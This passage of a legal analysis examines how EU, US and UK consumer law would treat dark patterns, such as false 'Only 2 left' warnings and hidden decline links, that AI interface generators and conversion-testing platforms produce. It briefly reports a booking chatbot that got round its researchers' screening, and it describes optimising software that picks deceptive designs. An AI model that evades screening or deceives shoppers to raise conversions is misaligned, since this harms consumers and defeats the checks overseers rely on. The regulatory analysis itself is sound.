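This wording does not mention purpose, so it would not help an owner to say they never asked for a countdown clock. Part of the industry wants a rule based on purpose instead. In a position paper written before the proposal, BVDW called the intention to manipulate "crucial" and wanted the term "dark pattern" kept for designs that specifically aim to change what users do. The phrase "likely to" fits a rule based on effects much better, although the word "manipulate" gives BVDW's view some support, since people usually manipulate each other on purpose.

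Article 10(1) is less clear about whether a deceptive interface is unlawful only if it is also likely to change a customer's decision. Suppose a generator adds a false line to the shoe shop's page saying that the business dates from 1987. Customers may well believe it, but few would buy shoes because of it. If the two halves of Article 10(1) are separate tests, likely deception is enough to make the line unlawful. But the word "otherwise" can also imply that deception counts only if it materially distorts behaviour, so the authority would still have to show a likely effect on what customers do. Parliament and the Council could settle this by rewording Article 10(1).

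The proposal also covers more kinds of decisions. Sibony and colleagues note that Article 3(3) would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A generated cancellation screen that persuades a member of the shoe club to stay could then break the rules even if the member buys nothing new.

Article 10 would protect only consumers, so a business that sells through a marketplace would still have to rely on the Digital Services Act.

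### Ten dark patterns on the blacklist

Article 10(2) refers to a new part of the blacklist, for deceptive designs that would be unfair whatever their effect on consumers. Dolejš counts 62 entries on the whole list, ten of them dark patterns. These ten include suggesting that a product is scarce, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes the scarcity ban as covering false claims that a product is almost sold out, so a true stock notice should remain lawful. A draft leaked two days before publication also targeted fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

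For designs that a generator might add to the shoe shop's site, the changes would be roughly these:

| Design | Under the Directive | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 left", with 40 pairs in the storeroom | Misleading if likely to change a decision | Blacklisted |
| Pale grey decline link below a large orange "Continue" button | Doubtful after *Compass Banca* | Blacklisted if the orange button seems to be the only option |
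| Decline button that reads "No thanks, I prefer paying full price" | Unfair only if likely to change a decision | Blacklisted |
| Countdown clock that restarts | Blacklisted if its purpose is to rush customers; otherwise misleading if likely to change a decision | The same, with Article 10(1) as a further ground |

The stock warning would become a simple case. An inspector would compare the number on the page with the number in the storeroom, and the shop could no longer use its test results to argue that 99% of visitors took no notice.

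The change matters more for the shoe club panel, where every statement is true. The new entry on highlighted options sets a narrower test than *Compass Banca*. Judges would have to decide what the page makes customers believe, but not whether a clearer link would have led them to choose differently. The shop could still reply that anyone who scrolls down can see the grey link, so judges would have to decide how faint a link can be before it stops looking like an option.

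These entries would not cover many of the dark patterns that Chen and colleagues found in generated shop components. For example, a red button beside an equally clear grey one does not hide anything, so an authority that objected to it would have to rely on the general ban in Article 10(1).

Much also depends on the exact wording of each entry. If Parliament and the Council gave the new entries a purpose requirement like the one for limited-time offers, the owner of a generated page could argue that nobody meant to create a false impression of scarcity.

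### Adding new patterns to the list

At present only Parliament and the Council can change the blacklist, by amending the Directive. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or modify entries on deceptive design through delegated acts. These are rules the Commission adopts under a power granted by an existing law, and either Parliament or the Council can block them.

Sibony and colleagues, who have argued for a similar power before, welcome this one but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not just the digital entries. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional dispute, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a ban that applies in all circumstances may be one of them.

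Even this faster procedure would be slow compared with software. A platform that tests pages on live visitors might find a profitable new trick within a week. To blacklist it, officials would first have to notice it, see it on enough sites to justify a rule, and describe it precisely enough for traders to know what to avoid. Until then, they could use the general ban, which judges a practice by its likely effect.

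### Breaches that are unfair in themselves

Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of a Chapter III obligation unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to prove a lack of diligence or material distortion, which the general clause requires. An owner who had carefully read every generated page would still be in breach if one of them broke a rule.

This helps authorities most with the chapter's specific duties. Article 11, for example, requires influencers to label each paid message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and anyone can check whether the label is there. This helps less with Article 10(1), because that article has its own test of likely effect.

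Article 29 would ban circumvention, which Sibony and colleagues summarise as any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III. This could matter for software that optimises around restrictions. For example, if the shoe shop's platform were barred from hiding the decline button, it might instead make the button take eight seconds to respond, because the delay produces almost as many memberships. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained got round their screening in a similar way.

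Circumventing a rule ordinarily means trying to get round it, which the owner of the slow button did not do. "Undermines", however, describes a result. If the final text keeps that emphasis on results, Article 29 could apply to a workaround that the software produced without the owner intending it.

### Pages that adapt to each visitor

The proposal is more cautious about personalisation. Article 12 would prohibit traders from using profiling to target advertisements at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and from using sensitive data, such as health information, to target anyone. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out.

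These provisions would probably not cover software that learns to show a false deadline only to credulous visitors, because the deadline is neither a targeted advertisement in the usual sense nor a personalised price. The knowledge requirement is also a problem, because the software may exploit a pattern in visitors' clicks without anyone at the shop knowing what those visitors have in common. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but Article 12 does not include one.

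An authority could still use Article 10, since a false deadline is likely to deceive the people who see it. Article 5(3) might also help, because it would extend the definition of vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgment. That could include a recent bereavement or heavy debts. An interface generated at runtime may identify these customers if it responds to signs of distress.

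### Is a page generator an "automated system"?

The proposal's rules for AI products concern software that shops for people. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry published by Legal 500, Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. A program that reorders washing powder when the packet runs low would qualify. Dolejš reports another law firm's view that simple rule-based tools could also qualify, because the definition does not depend on the AI Act's definition of AI.

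A tool that writes a checkout page and hands over the file does not fit, because the file has no legal effect until somebody publishes it, and the shop's ordering system then concludes the contracts. A platform that rewrites the live page, changes the prices and accepts orders comes much closer to fitting, because each order it accepts binds the shop.

But fitting the definition would make little difference, because Article 26 applies only to traders that make automated systems available to consumers. The user of the testing platform is the shoe shop, a business, rather than the people who need protection from the platform's pages.

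Article 26 would apply if the shop offered customers an assistant that could buy shoes for them. On first use, customers would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the assistant buy without asking. They could change this setting at any time. If the assistant's provider received payment for proposing a purchase, or had a conflict of interest with the seller, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the setting.

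Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the impact assessment cites, considers these the proposal's most innovative provisions, according to Dolejš. He sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents" that claim to serve the customer while working for a seller. This conflict of interest does not arise with a page generator, which is the shop's tool from the start.

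An assistant that composes its own confirmation page would be an automated system under Article 26, and the page would be an interface under Article 10. The page might give "Buy automatically from now on" a large orange button and put the other settings in small grey text. People can also tire of confirmation requests and click through them without reading. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner.

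A harder problem arises when an agent buys from a generated page that no person ever sees. The shop might argue that its false "Only 2 left" deceived software, not a consumer. The proposal's preamble weighs against that argument, since it provides that people keep their consumer rights when they use an agent, even one that buys without asking. However, Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information when both sides of a sale are automated. That makes sense for two programs exchanging data, but Parliament and the Council may want to make sure it doesn't reduce what the customer can later check.

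### Influencers as a model for the supply chain

Article 10 puts its duty on traders. A company that supplies an interface generator is a trader in the ordinary sense of the word, and "design" fairly describes what its product does. But Chapter III covers only business-to-consumer practices, and the supplier sells to the shop. The text gives an authority some basis for arguing that the supplier helped design a consumer interface, but it does not state that suppliers are responsible.

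For influencers, the proposal does address the chain of businesses behind a message. Influencers would have their own duties, and Article 11(6) would require brands that use them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that they comply with those duties.

If this rule were copied directly, the shoe shop would have to ensure that its generator produced lawful pages. That would add little, because the shop is already responsible for its own site. The rule also depends on bargaining power that the shop doesn't have. A sports brand can write conditions into an influencer's contract and withhold payment, while a small shop accepts a software company's standard terms.

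A more useful version would instead make the supplier ensure that the tool's designs comply. In February, the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) proposed something similar for consent banners. Many sites get these banners from specialist companies, and EDRi wanted those companies to be accountable for manipulative templates. The supplier of an interface generator is in a similar position, except that its tool writes a new design for each customer.

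Suppliers could reasonably object that they don't know how many shoes a shop has in stock, which is a good reason to leave the shop responsible for the accuracy of its stock figures and discounts. The objection is much weaker for a pre-ticked box or a pop-up without a close button, because the supplier can detect these without knowing anything about the shop's business.

### Fines and the starting date

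The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, an infringement qualifies if it harms or is likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, and those states together have at least two thirds of the EU's population.

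National authorities would handle smaller cross-border cases. Each country would have to set its maximum fine for these cases at no less than 4% of the trader's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figures are available. A shoe shop with a turnover of €500,000 in those countries could be fined €20,000, or more if national law set a higher maximum.

The threshold for the Commission's fines works better for cases against large retailers than for generated pages. If one supplier's tool put the same hidden decline link on 1,000 small shops' sites, consumers across the EU would encounter it, but each shop would have committed a separate, small infringement. The Commission could treat these as one widespread infringement only if it could hold the supplier responsible.

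The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. If Parliament and the Council completed it by the end of 2027, traders would have until the end of 2028. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short for a law that requires changes to interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Suppliers of generators could change their instructions to the model in a day, although the audit by Chen and colleagues suggests that instructions alone would not remove every dark pattern. Pages already online would stay unchanged until each shop found and replaced them.

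### Reactions to the proposal

BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, supports the proposal and expects it to introduce "clearer guardrails" (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). The digital-rights group EDRi had asked for considerably more. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, EDRi policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) credits the Commission's team with years of serious work and welcomes several of the new rules, but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users.

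EDRi's February paper proposed a duty of fairness that would cover optimisation systems as well as the interfaces they produce, with the burden of proof on traders. This would be a large change for generated pages, because Article 10 requires an authority to find a page that is likely to deceive, while under EDRi's approach it could ask the shoe shop to show that its testing platform was fair. A platform that counts mistaken sales as successes would be hard to defend. The disadvantage is that a small shop would need its supplier's help to prove the fairness of software it neither built nor understands.

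In May, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, suggested instead extending the law's definition of commercial practices to all the designs and interactions people encounter online. It also suggested a standard of "digital professional diligence", which a trader would breach by exploiting its technical advantage over customers. That would give courts a clearer basis for asking what a trader should have checked before letting software rewrite a page.

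Industry groups opposed the direction of the plans before seeing the final text. In a joint letter of 16 March 2026, published as DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), business associations expressed "serious and growing concern" and argued that the initiative contradicted the EU's promises of simpler rules and greater competitiveness. The Commission has since paired the proposal with a directive meant to simplify other consumer rules, which addresses part of the complaint. A trader who sells in several countries may also find one regulation easier to follow than 27 national laws.

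The Commission's main figure in reply is the impact assessment's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this includes the value of people's lost time. It amounts to about €30 a year for each person in the EU. Because the estimate covers the whole set of measures, from subscriptions to games, it doesn't show how much harm generated interfaces cause.

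How much the measures prevent depends on how often authorities use them. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of researchers' statements from the Science Media Center Germany, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) regard the proposal as an important response to changing digital markets. They think it could combine consumer protection with fair competition and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently.

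## United States law: the Federal Trade Commission and the states

The United States has no general federal statute on dark patterns. The FTC pursues them mainly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938, and under a 2010 statute on online subscriptions. States enforce their own consumer laws, and a few have privacy laws that define dark patterns.

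Suppose an American shoe shop publishes the same generated checkout page as its European counterpart, with the false "Only 2 left" warning and the shoe club panel. In this version, club membership costs $5 a month.

### Deception and unfairness

A practice breaches Section 5 if it is deceptive or unfair, and there is a separate test for each. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement that courts generally follow, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A representation or omission is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do, such as whether they buy a product.

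The stock warning is false and likely to hurry shoppers, so it easily meets this test. The FTC and the courts presume that express claims are material, so the shop would have to show that the warning did not affect shoppers' decisions. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the authority has to show that the warning probably affected them.

The shoe club panel is harder to call deceptive because its small print is accurate. But American courts judge a sales message by its overall impression, so it can be deceptive even if its small print is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted cheques for $3.50. The small print on the back said that cashing the cheque signed the recipient up for an internet service with a monthly charge. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and fewer than 1% of them ever used the service. A federal appeals court held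 that the mailing was deceptive. The usage figures were strong evidence that customers had misunderstood, and the FTC could prove them without finding out what the company had intended.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test suits designs that contain no false statement, such as a cancellation process that loops back to its start. According to the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so Section 5 is easier to apply than the EU's AI Act to a $5 membership. The shop would probably argue that customers could have avoided the charge by reading the small print, and the FTC would reply that customers would not expect a button for buying shoes to start a subscription.

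Neither test requires intent, and courts have long held that a seller's good faith is no defence to a charge of deception. The shop therefore breaches Section 5 even if its owner never asked for or noticed the stock warning.

### The online subscription statute

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010, covers online sales with a "negative option", meaning that the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Free trials that turn into paid subscriptions are one example, and memberships that renew until the customer cancels are another. The seller must:

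- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the customer's billing information;
- obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
- provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

ROSCA applies to "any person" who charges or attempts to charge a consumer in such a sale. The shoe shop charges for the membership, so it has to comply no matter who designed the panel. The FTC has also acted against suppliers of AI tools. The panel probably fails the first two duties, because the price is in small print and the "Continue" button doesn't mention a club.

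### Where knowledge matters

A company's knowledge affects how much it pays and whether its executives pay too. The tests for civil penalties and personal liability in the last two rows come from the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in the FTC's case against Amazon.

| What the FTC seeks | What it must show about knowledge |
|---|---|
| An order to stop the practice | Nothing |
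| Refunds for a breach of ROSCA | Nothing |
| Refunds for a breach of Section 5 alone | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalties for a breach of ROSCA | The company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful |
| Personal liability of an executive | The executive knew of the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and avoided finding out |

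The executive must also have taken part in the practice or had the authority to control it.

In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could no longer use a quicker route to recover consumers' money. To get refunds under Section 5 alone, the FTC now has to win an administrative order and then prove the company's dishonesty to a court, unless the company settles. If the shoe shop's software wrote the false stock warning overnight, the FTC could make the shop remove it but might recover nothing for the customers who hurried to buy. The agency can go straight to court for refunds on the membership, though, because a breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule.

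### Epic Games and the single button

In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. Players buy costumes and other items with a virtual currency called V-bucks. When the FTC announced the final order in March 2023, it called Fortnite's button layout "counterintuitive, inconsistent, and confusing" and said that players could incur an unwanted charge by pressing one button. Some were charged while trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item.

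The FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) also describes how Epic saved parents' card details by default, which let children buy V-bucks without entering a PIN or the card's security code. When customers disputed unauthorised charges, Epic deactivated their accounts, often permanently, so they lost the content they had paid for.

The FTC treated these practices as unfair. An unauthorised charge is a clear financial injury, and players can't reasonably avoid a purchase if they don't realise that pressing a button will make one. The FTC didn't need to prove that Epic knew about the problem, but it had plenty of evidence that Epic did, including more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Employees had also pointed out the dark patterns and recommended adding a confirmation step for purchases, according to WilmerHale's *Settlement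 with Epic Games Highlights Continued Focus by Regulators* (2022).

The order bars Epic from using dark patterns to charge people and requires their affirmative consent. Cancelling a charge must also be as simple as making it, as Venable's *Ready, Aim, Fire* (2022) explains. The $520 million total often given in news reports includes a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy. Because Epic settled, no court ruled on whether its buttons were unfair.

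### Amazon Prime and the clearer page that lost

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership for faster delivery and other benefits. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), customers clicked through the checkout using large orange "Continue" buttons, then reached a page with an orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking that button enrolled them in Prime, even if they never completed their order. To decline, they had to find a link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

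Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Canceling on a phone took at least eight pages and eight taps. The FTC alleged that Amazon measured the success of the process by how many cancellations it prevented.

Amazon's own experiments were some of the FTC's best evidence. In 2018 a team tested clearer designs on a small share of American customers. It changed the button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link to "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Sign-ups fell, and Prime's managers ended the project. The following year a senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, told staff to improve the process only "while not hurting signups".

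Amazon tried again in September 2020, when it gave American customers a clearer page with a "No thanks" button and a visible price. Sign-ups fell again. By November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and in December executives restored the old design. The FTC attributes the changes Amazon decided on in 2021 to pressure from American and European regulators.

This process is much like a conversion loop, except that managers rather than software chose the winning page. One internal memo noted that clearer pages looked like failures because staff had used the confusing page as the baseline and measured only the effect on sign-ups and paid memberships. The memo proposed also considering members' trust and the brand's value. But Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers, and the researchers who wanted clearer pages had no authority to change them.

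A fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that the missing customers would have joined by mistake, because a plainer page may also persuade fewer people who would enjoy the service. But Amazon had other evidence. When it asked departing members why they were leaving, some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it also estimated how many subscribers did not know they had Prime. The public version of the complaint omits the figures, but Amazon's work shows that a company can estimate its mistaken sales.

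Amazon disputed the FTC's account. Several employees testified that only a small number of people had joined unintentionally. The three executives the FTC also sued testified that they had constantly tried to improve the customer experience and did not believe the pages were deceptive.

In September 2025, shortly after the trial began, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion. The FTC announced a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. The refunds average about $43 per person, a little less than three months of membership at the 2023 price of $14.99 a month. The whole settlement equals about five weeks of Prime's subscription fees, based on the complaint's figure of $25 billion a year.

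Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms prominently and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Ho's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports that Amazon says it only has to keep the processes it had already introduced. According to the National Law Review, the order's conditions will affect the company for the next decade and require it to keep detailed records.

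### What the judge could decide from screenshots

Eight days before the settlement, Judge John Chun had decided the parts of the case that did not need a trial. He found that Amazon had breached ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Images of the checkout showed the payment page first and the terms on the next page. The judge needed no evidence about Amazon's motives or how many customers it had confused.

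Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms before obtaining consent to use the card. The judge answered that ROSCA requires disclosure before the seller obtains the billing information. A company may offer to fill in a saved card only after disclosing the terms.

An interface generator could easily repeat this mistake by producing a checkout that collects card details on one page and offers a membership on the next. The seller would then breach ROSCA even if the offer were honest and easy to decline. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Amazon personalised its main offer page using customers' earlier interactions and the contents of their baskets. The court still found a breach, because the breach depended on the order of the pages and not on what the offer said.

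The judge left the questions of layout to a jury, holding that a reasonable jury could agree with either side about whether Amazon disclosed the terms clearly and obtained informed consent. The FTC had evidence that some customers saw no way to complete their purchase except the orange button, while Amazon had evidence that people who see a grey "No Thanks" link beside an orange trial button usually understand what the orange button does. The shoe club panel would raise the same difficulty, as it does in Europe after *Compass Banca*.

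Judge Chun also left the jury to decide whether Iliad was a "simple" way to cancel. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed". Amazon's surveys suggested that customers could find the process and complete it. But many people who started cancelling and did not finish used no Prime benefits over the next 90 days, which suggests they had wanted to leave.

### The same cases without the internal documents

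The FTC's unfairness case over Fortnite's shop would probably survive even if an interface generator had designed the shop and no employee had ever commented on it. The FTC would have no staff warnings to quote, but it could still show what the buttons did and how often customers demanded their money back. The million complaints came from players, so they would exist whoever had designed the screen, and Epic would find it hard to plead ignorance once it had started receiving them.

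If the shoe shop's panel leads 120 people to sign up by mistake at $5 a month, perhaps ten will notice and complain. If the software has redesigned the panel every week, those ten may describe different pages, and the owner and the FTC may not notice a pattern.

Without the documents, the ruling on the order of Amazon's pages would also be the same. To make its case on consent and cancellation, the FTC would have to rely on surveys, expert witnesses and records of who used the service. It would no longer have the kind of evidence jurors tend to remember, such as an employee's description of unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

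The trader's experiments might still provide evidence. A platform that tests pages automatically has to record which version performed better, at least while the test runs. If the trader keeps those records, they may show that a page with a visible price performed worse than one without it. That would be evidence of the design's effect, but not that anyone at the company knew why the clearer page performed worse.

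That gap matters most for the $1 billion penalty. The test for civil penalties includes knowledge "fairly implied" from the circumstances, so the FTC does not need an admission and can rely on what a reasonable person would have known about both the law and the conduct. A company with millions of subscribers would struggle to claim that it had never heard of ROSCA. There was also evidence that Amazon knew of the statute in 2021, when the FTC told it about the investigation. A trader that leaves a generated page unchanged after such a notice has little excuse.

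A small shop has a better argument, at least at first. Its owner may not have known that the software had moved the membership terms, and the FTC would have to show that a reasonable owner would have found out. The possible penalties are still large, because Judge Chun held that a new claim arises each time a company charges someone in breach of ROSCA. If 120 people paid monthly for a year, there would be 1,440 charges. At a maximum of more than $50,000 per violation, the theoretical total is over $72 million. A court must consider a company's culpability and ability to pay, so the actual penalty would be a tiny fraction of this.

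Executives would benefit most from the lack of documents. The judge held that two Amazon executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any breach the FTC proved against the company. They had authority over the Prime pages and had repeatedly received reports about customers' problems. The FTC did not have to show that they intended to defraud anyone. Grandinetti's liability was left for trial, partly because the Prime department did not report to him directly until 2021.

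If software had chosen every page and sent its managers only sales figures, the FTC could still prove that the managers controlled it, but proving knowledge would be much harder. The FTC could reasonably argue that an executive who orders more sign-ups and never looks at the pages is recklessly indifferent to whether they mislead people. The order against Lindsay and Ghani doesn't settle that argument, because they had read the reports.

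The knowledge tests also give companies a reason not to study whether their customers meant to subscribe. Amazon produced much of the evidence against itself because it employed people to look for customers' frustrations. A company that automates its design and never asks whether customers meant to subscribe will have less such evidence. The standard of what a reasonable company should have known reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

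### The "click to cancel" rule

ROSCA does not define "simple" cancellation, so the jury in the Amazon case would have had to decide what it means. The FTC had tried to be more specific in October 2024, when it adopted its "click to cancel" rule. The rule required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up, and to let customers who joined online cancel online. It also covered subscriptions sold by telephone or in person, which ROSCA does not.

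On 8 July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit vacated the whole rule because the FTC had not carried out a required preliminary analysis, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026). The FTC must publish this analysis, which compares a rule's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, early in the rulemaking if the rule's annual effect on the economy will exceed $100 million. The FTC had first estimated a smaller effect. Because the decision rested on this procedural failure, the agency could still adopt a similar rule if it followed the required procedure.

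The ruling restored the original 1973 version. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, that version covers only "prenotification" plans. A traditional book club, for example, announces each month's book and sends it unless the member refuses in time. The shoe club sends no such announcements, so the 1973 rule would not apply.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking on negative option plans in March 2026. Its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) asks the public whether the old rule needs amending. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the document contains no draft text and asks whether a new rule is necessary. The alternatives it mentions include consumer education, guidance for businesses and enforcement of existing statutes. The previous attempt took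 five years to get from this stage to a final rule.

For now, the FTC has to challenge subscription designs one company at a time, under ROSCA and Section 5. In April 2025 it sued Uber over its Uber One membership, alleging that some customers had to go through as many as 23 screens to cancel. An order in such a case binds only the companies and people it names, although other sellers may copy the changes to avoid being sued. A new rule requiring cancelling to be as easy as joining would especially help with generated pages, because a supplier could build that requirement into its software more easily than it could predict what a jury would consider "simple".

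New York City has its own rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026 and requires cancellation to be as easy as signing up, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

### California and Colorado define the dark pattern

Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but they can sue under many state consumer-protection statutes, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. Most of these statutes use general words such as "unfair" or "deceptive". State privacy laws are more specific. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines a dark pattern as an interface designed or manipulated with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The Colorado Privacy Act has almost the same definition.

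The definition refers to the interface's effect, although the word "designed" could suggest that someone must have meant to impair the choice. California's privacy regulations treat a business's intent as a factor to consider but "not determinative." If a business did not intend its interface to impair users' choices but knows that it does and leaves it in place, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business.

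These provisions fit a generated interface better than Brignull's original idea of a planned trick, but they leave one case unclear. Suppose the shoe shop's software hides the option to refuse data sharing, and the owner has neither noticed nor deliberately avoided noticing. The owner could argue that the regulations would hardly mention knowledge if the effect alone were enough. The better reading is probably that the effect alone can be enough, because the regulations first define a dark pattern by its effect and mention knowledge only afterwards. A regulator would still have an easier case if it had first warned the owner.

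California's regulations also require that choosing the more private option take no longer and be no harder than choosing the less private one. A banner that offers "Accept All" and "More Information" fails this test, while one with "Accept All" and "Decline All" can pass. Under Colorado's rules, common use alone doesn't show that a design isn't a dark pattern, so an owner can't defend a design just by saying that the generator copied what most shops do.

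In both states, an agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. If the "Continue" button also let the shop pass on the customer's email address, clicking it would not authorise that where the law requires consent. This protects people less in California than it would under the GDPR, because Californian businesses can generally sell adults' data until they object. Businesses do need consent to sell the data of children under 16, for example, or to resume selling an adult's data after an objection. The design rules also cover the forms people use to object, so a shop cannot hide them. The privacy laws do not cancel the $5 membership.

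Many small shops fall outside these laws. California's law applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million. It also applies to smaller businesses that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, or that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households. A small shop with a busy website could reach the last threshold through its advertising trackers.

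In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly over its cookie settings. Visitors needed two steps to turn off advertising cookies but only one to turn them back on. Honda used another company's privacy tool, and the agency held Honda responsible for how the tool worked.

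## Who answers for a generated design: the trader, the tool supplier or the model developer

California's privacy agency fined Honda for its cookie settings, not the company whose tool produced them. Two months later, the agency took the same approach with Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer whose cookie banner had not worked properly for 40 days. The retailer had relied on an outside company's privacy tool without checking it, and had to pay $345,178.

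Authorities have good reasons to start with the business named on the site, since it is easy to find and keeps the money from any mistaken sales. But if the fault lies in a tool that a thousand other shops also use, action against one shop leaves the other sites unchanged.

### The trader and the employee comparison

Britain's main consumer authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells traders in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they answer for an AI agent they use "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or provides it. An AI agent here is software that carries out tasks such as answering customers' questions or processing refunds.

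The CMA published this guidance in March 2026. It is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The underlying duties come mainly from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced Britain's version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in April 2025 and kept most of its tests. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

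The guidance concerns agents, and a tool that writes a checkout page and hands over the file barely counts as one. But the CMA gives a fairly close example, in which a business uses an AI agent to run a marketing campaign. The CMA asks for accurate prices that include all unavoidable charges, genuine offers, and regular review by someone with appropriate experience. The shoe shop's false countdown clock would fall short of those standards whether an agent posted it or the owner pasted in the code.

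The same reasoning applies to generated designs because it depends on who is selling, not on how independently the software works. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

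In *Spotlight on agentic AI*, the law firm Bristows asks whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense, since it has no legal personality. This could matter when software concludes a contract, but it matters much less for a generated page, which is simply something the shop shows its customers.

The CMA's practical advice is harder to apply to generated designs. It expects businesses to train their agents to comply with consumer law, or to check that the supplier has done so. A small shop owner can't retrain a commercial language model but can change the prompt. However, Chen and colleagues found that a plain instruction to avoid deception still left dark patterns in nearly half of the components. The remaining option is to read the page and click through it, which works for a single checkout but not for a platform that generates dozens of versions a day.

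The CMA also recommends testing an agent's performance before deployment, and mentions A/B testing as one method. But if a trader measures a page generator's performance only by conversion rate, the test will tend to select designs with a false countdown clock. The trader therefore has to measure something else as well, such as refunds or whether customers knew what they had bought.

### Personal agents and what their suppliers know

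On 30 October 2026 the CMA and three other British regulators (the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom) issued a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of companies that launch such agents.

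Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days later. The CMA (2026) said in a statement that day that suppliers "will always have far more information than their customers do" about the limitations and risks of these products, and must act on those risks. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after discussions with the CMA.

These duties do not apply to the supplier of a page generator in the same way. Meta offers Muse to consumers, so Meta is itself the trader. The generator's supplier deals with the shoe shop, which British consumer law does not treat as a consumer.

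Yet the CMA's argument about information also applies to the shop's owner. The supplier knows what its system prompt contains and can test what the tool adds to a checkout, while the owner sees only the generated pages. If greater knowledge justifies greater responsibility for Muse, it is hard to see why it should be irrelevant when the customer is a florist or a shoe shop.

### When a supplier acts on a trader's behalf

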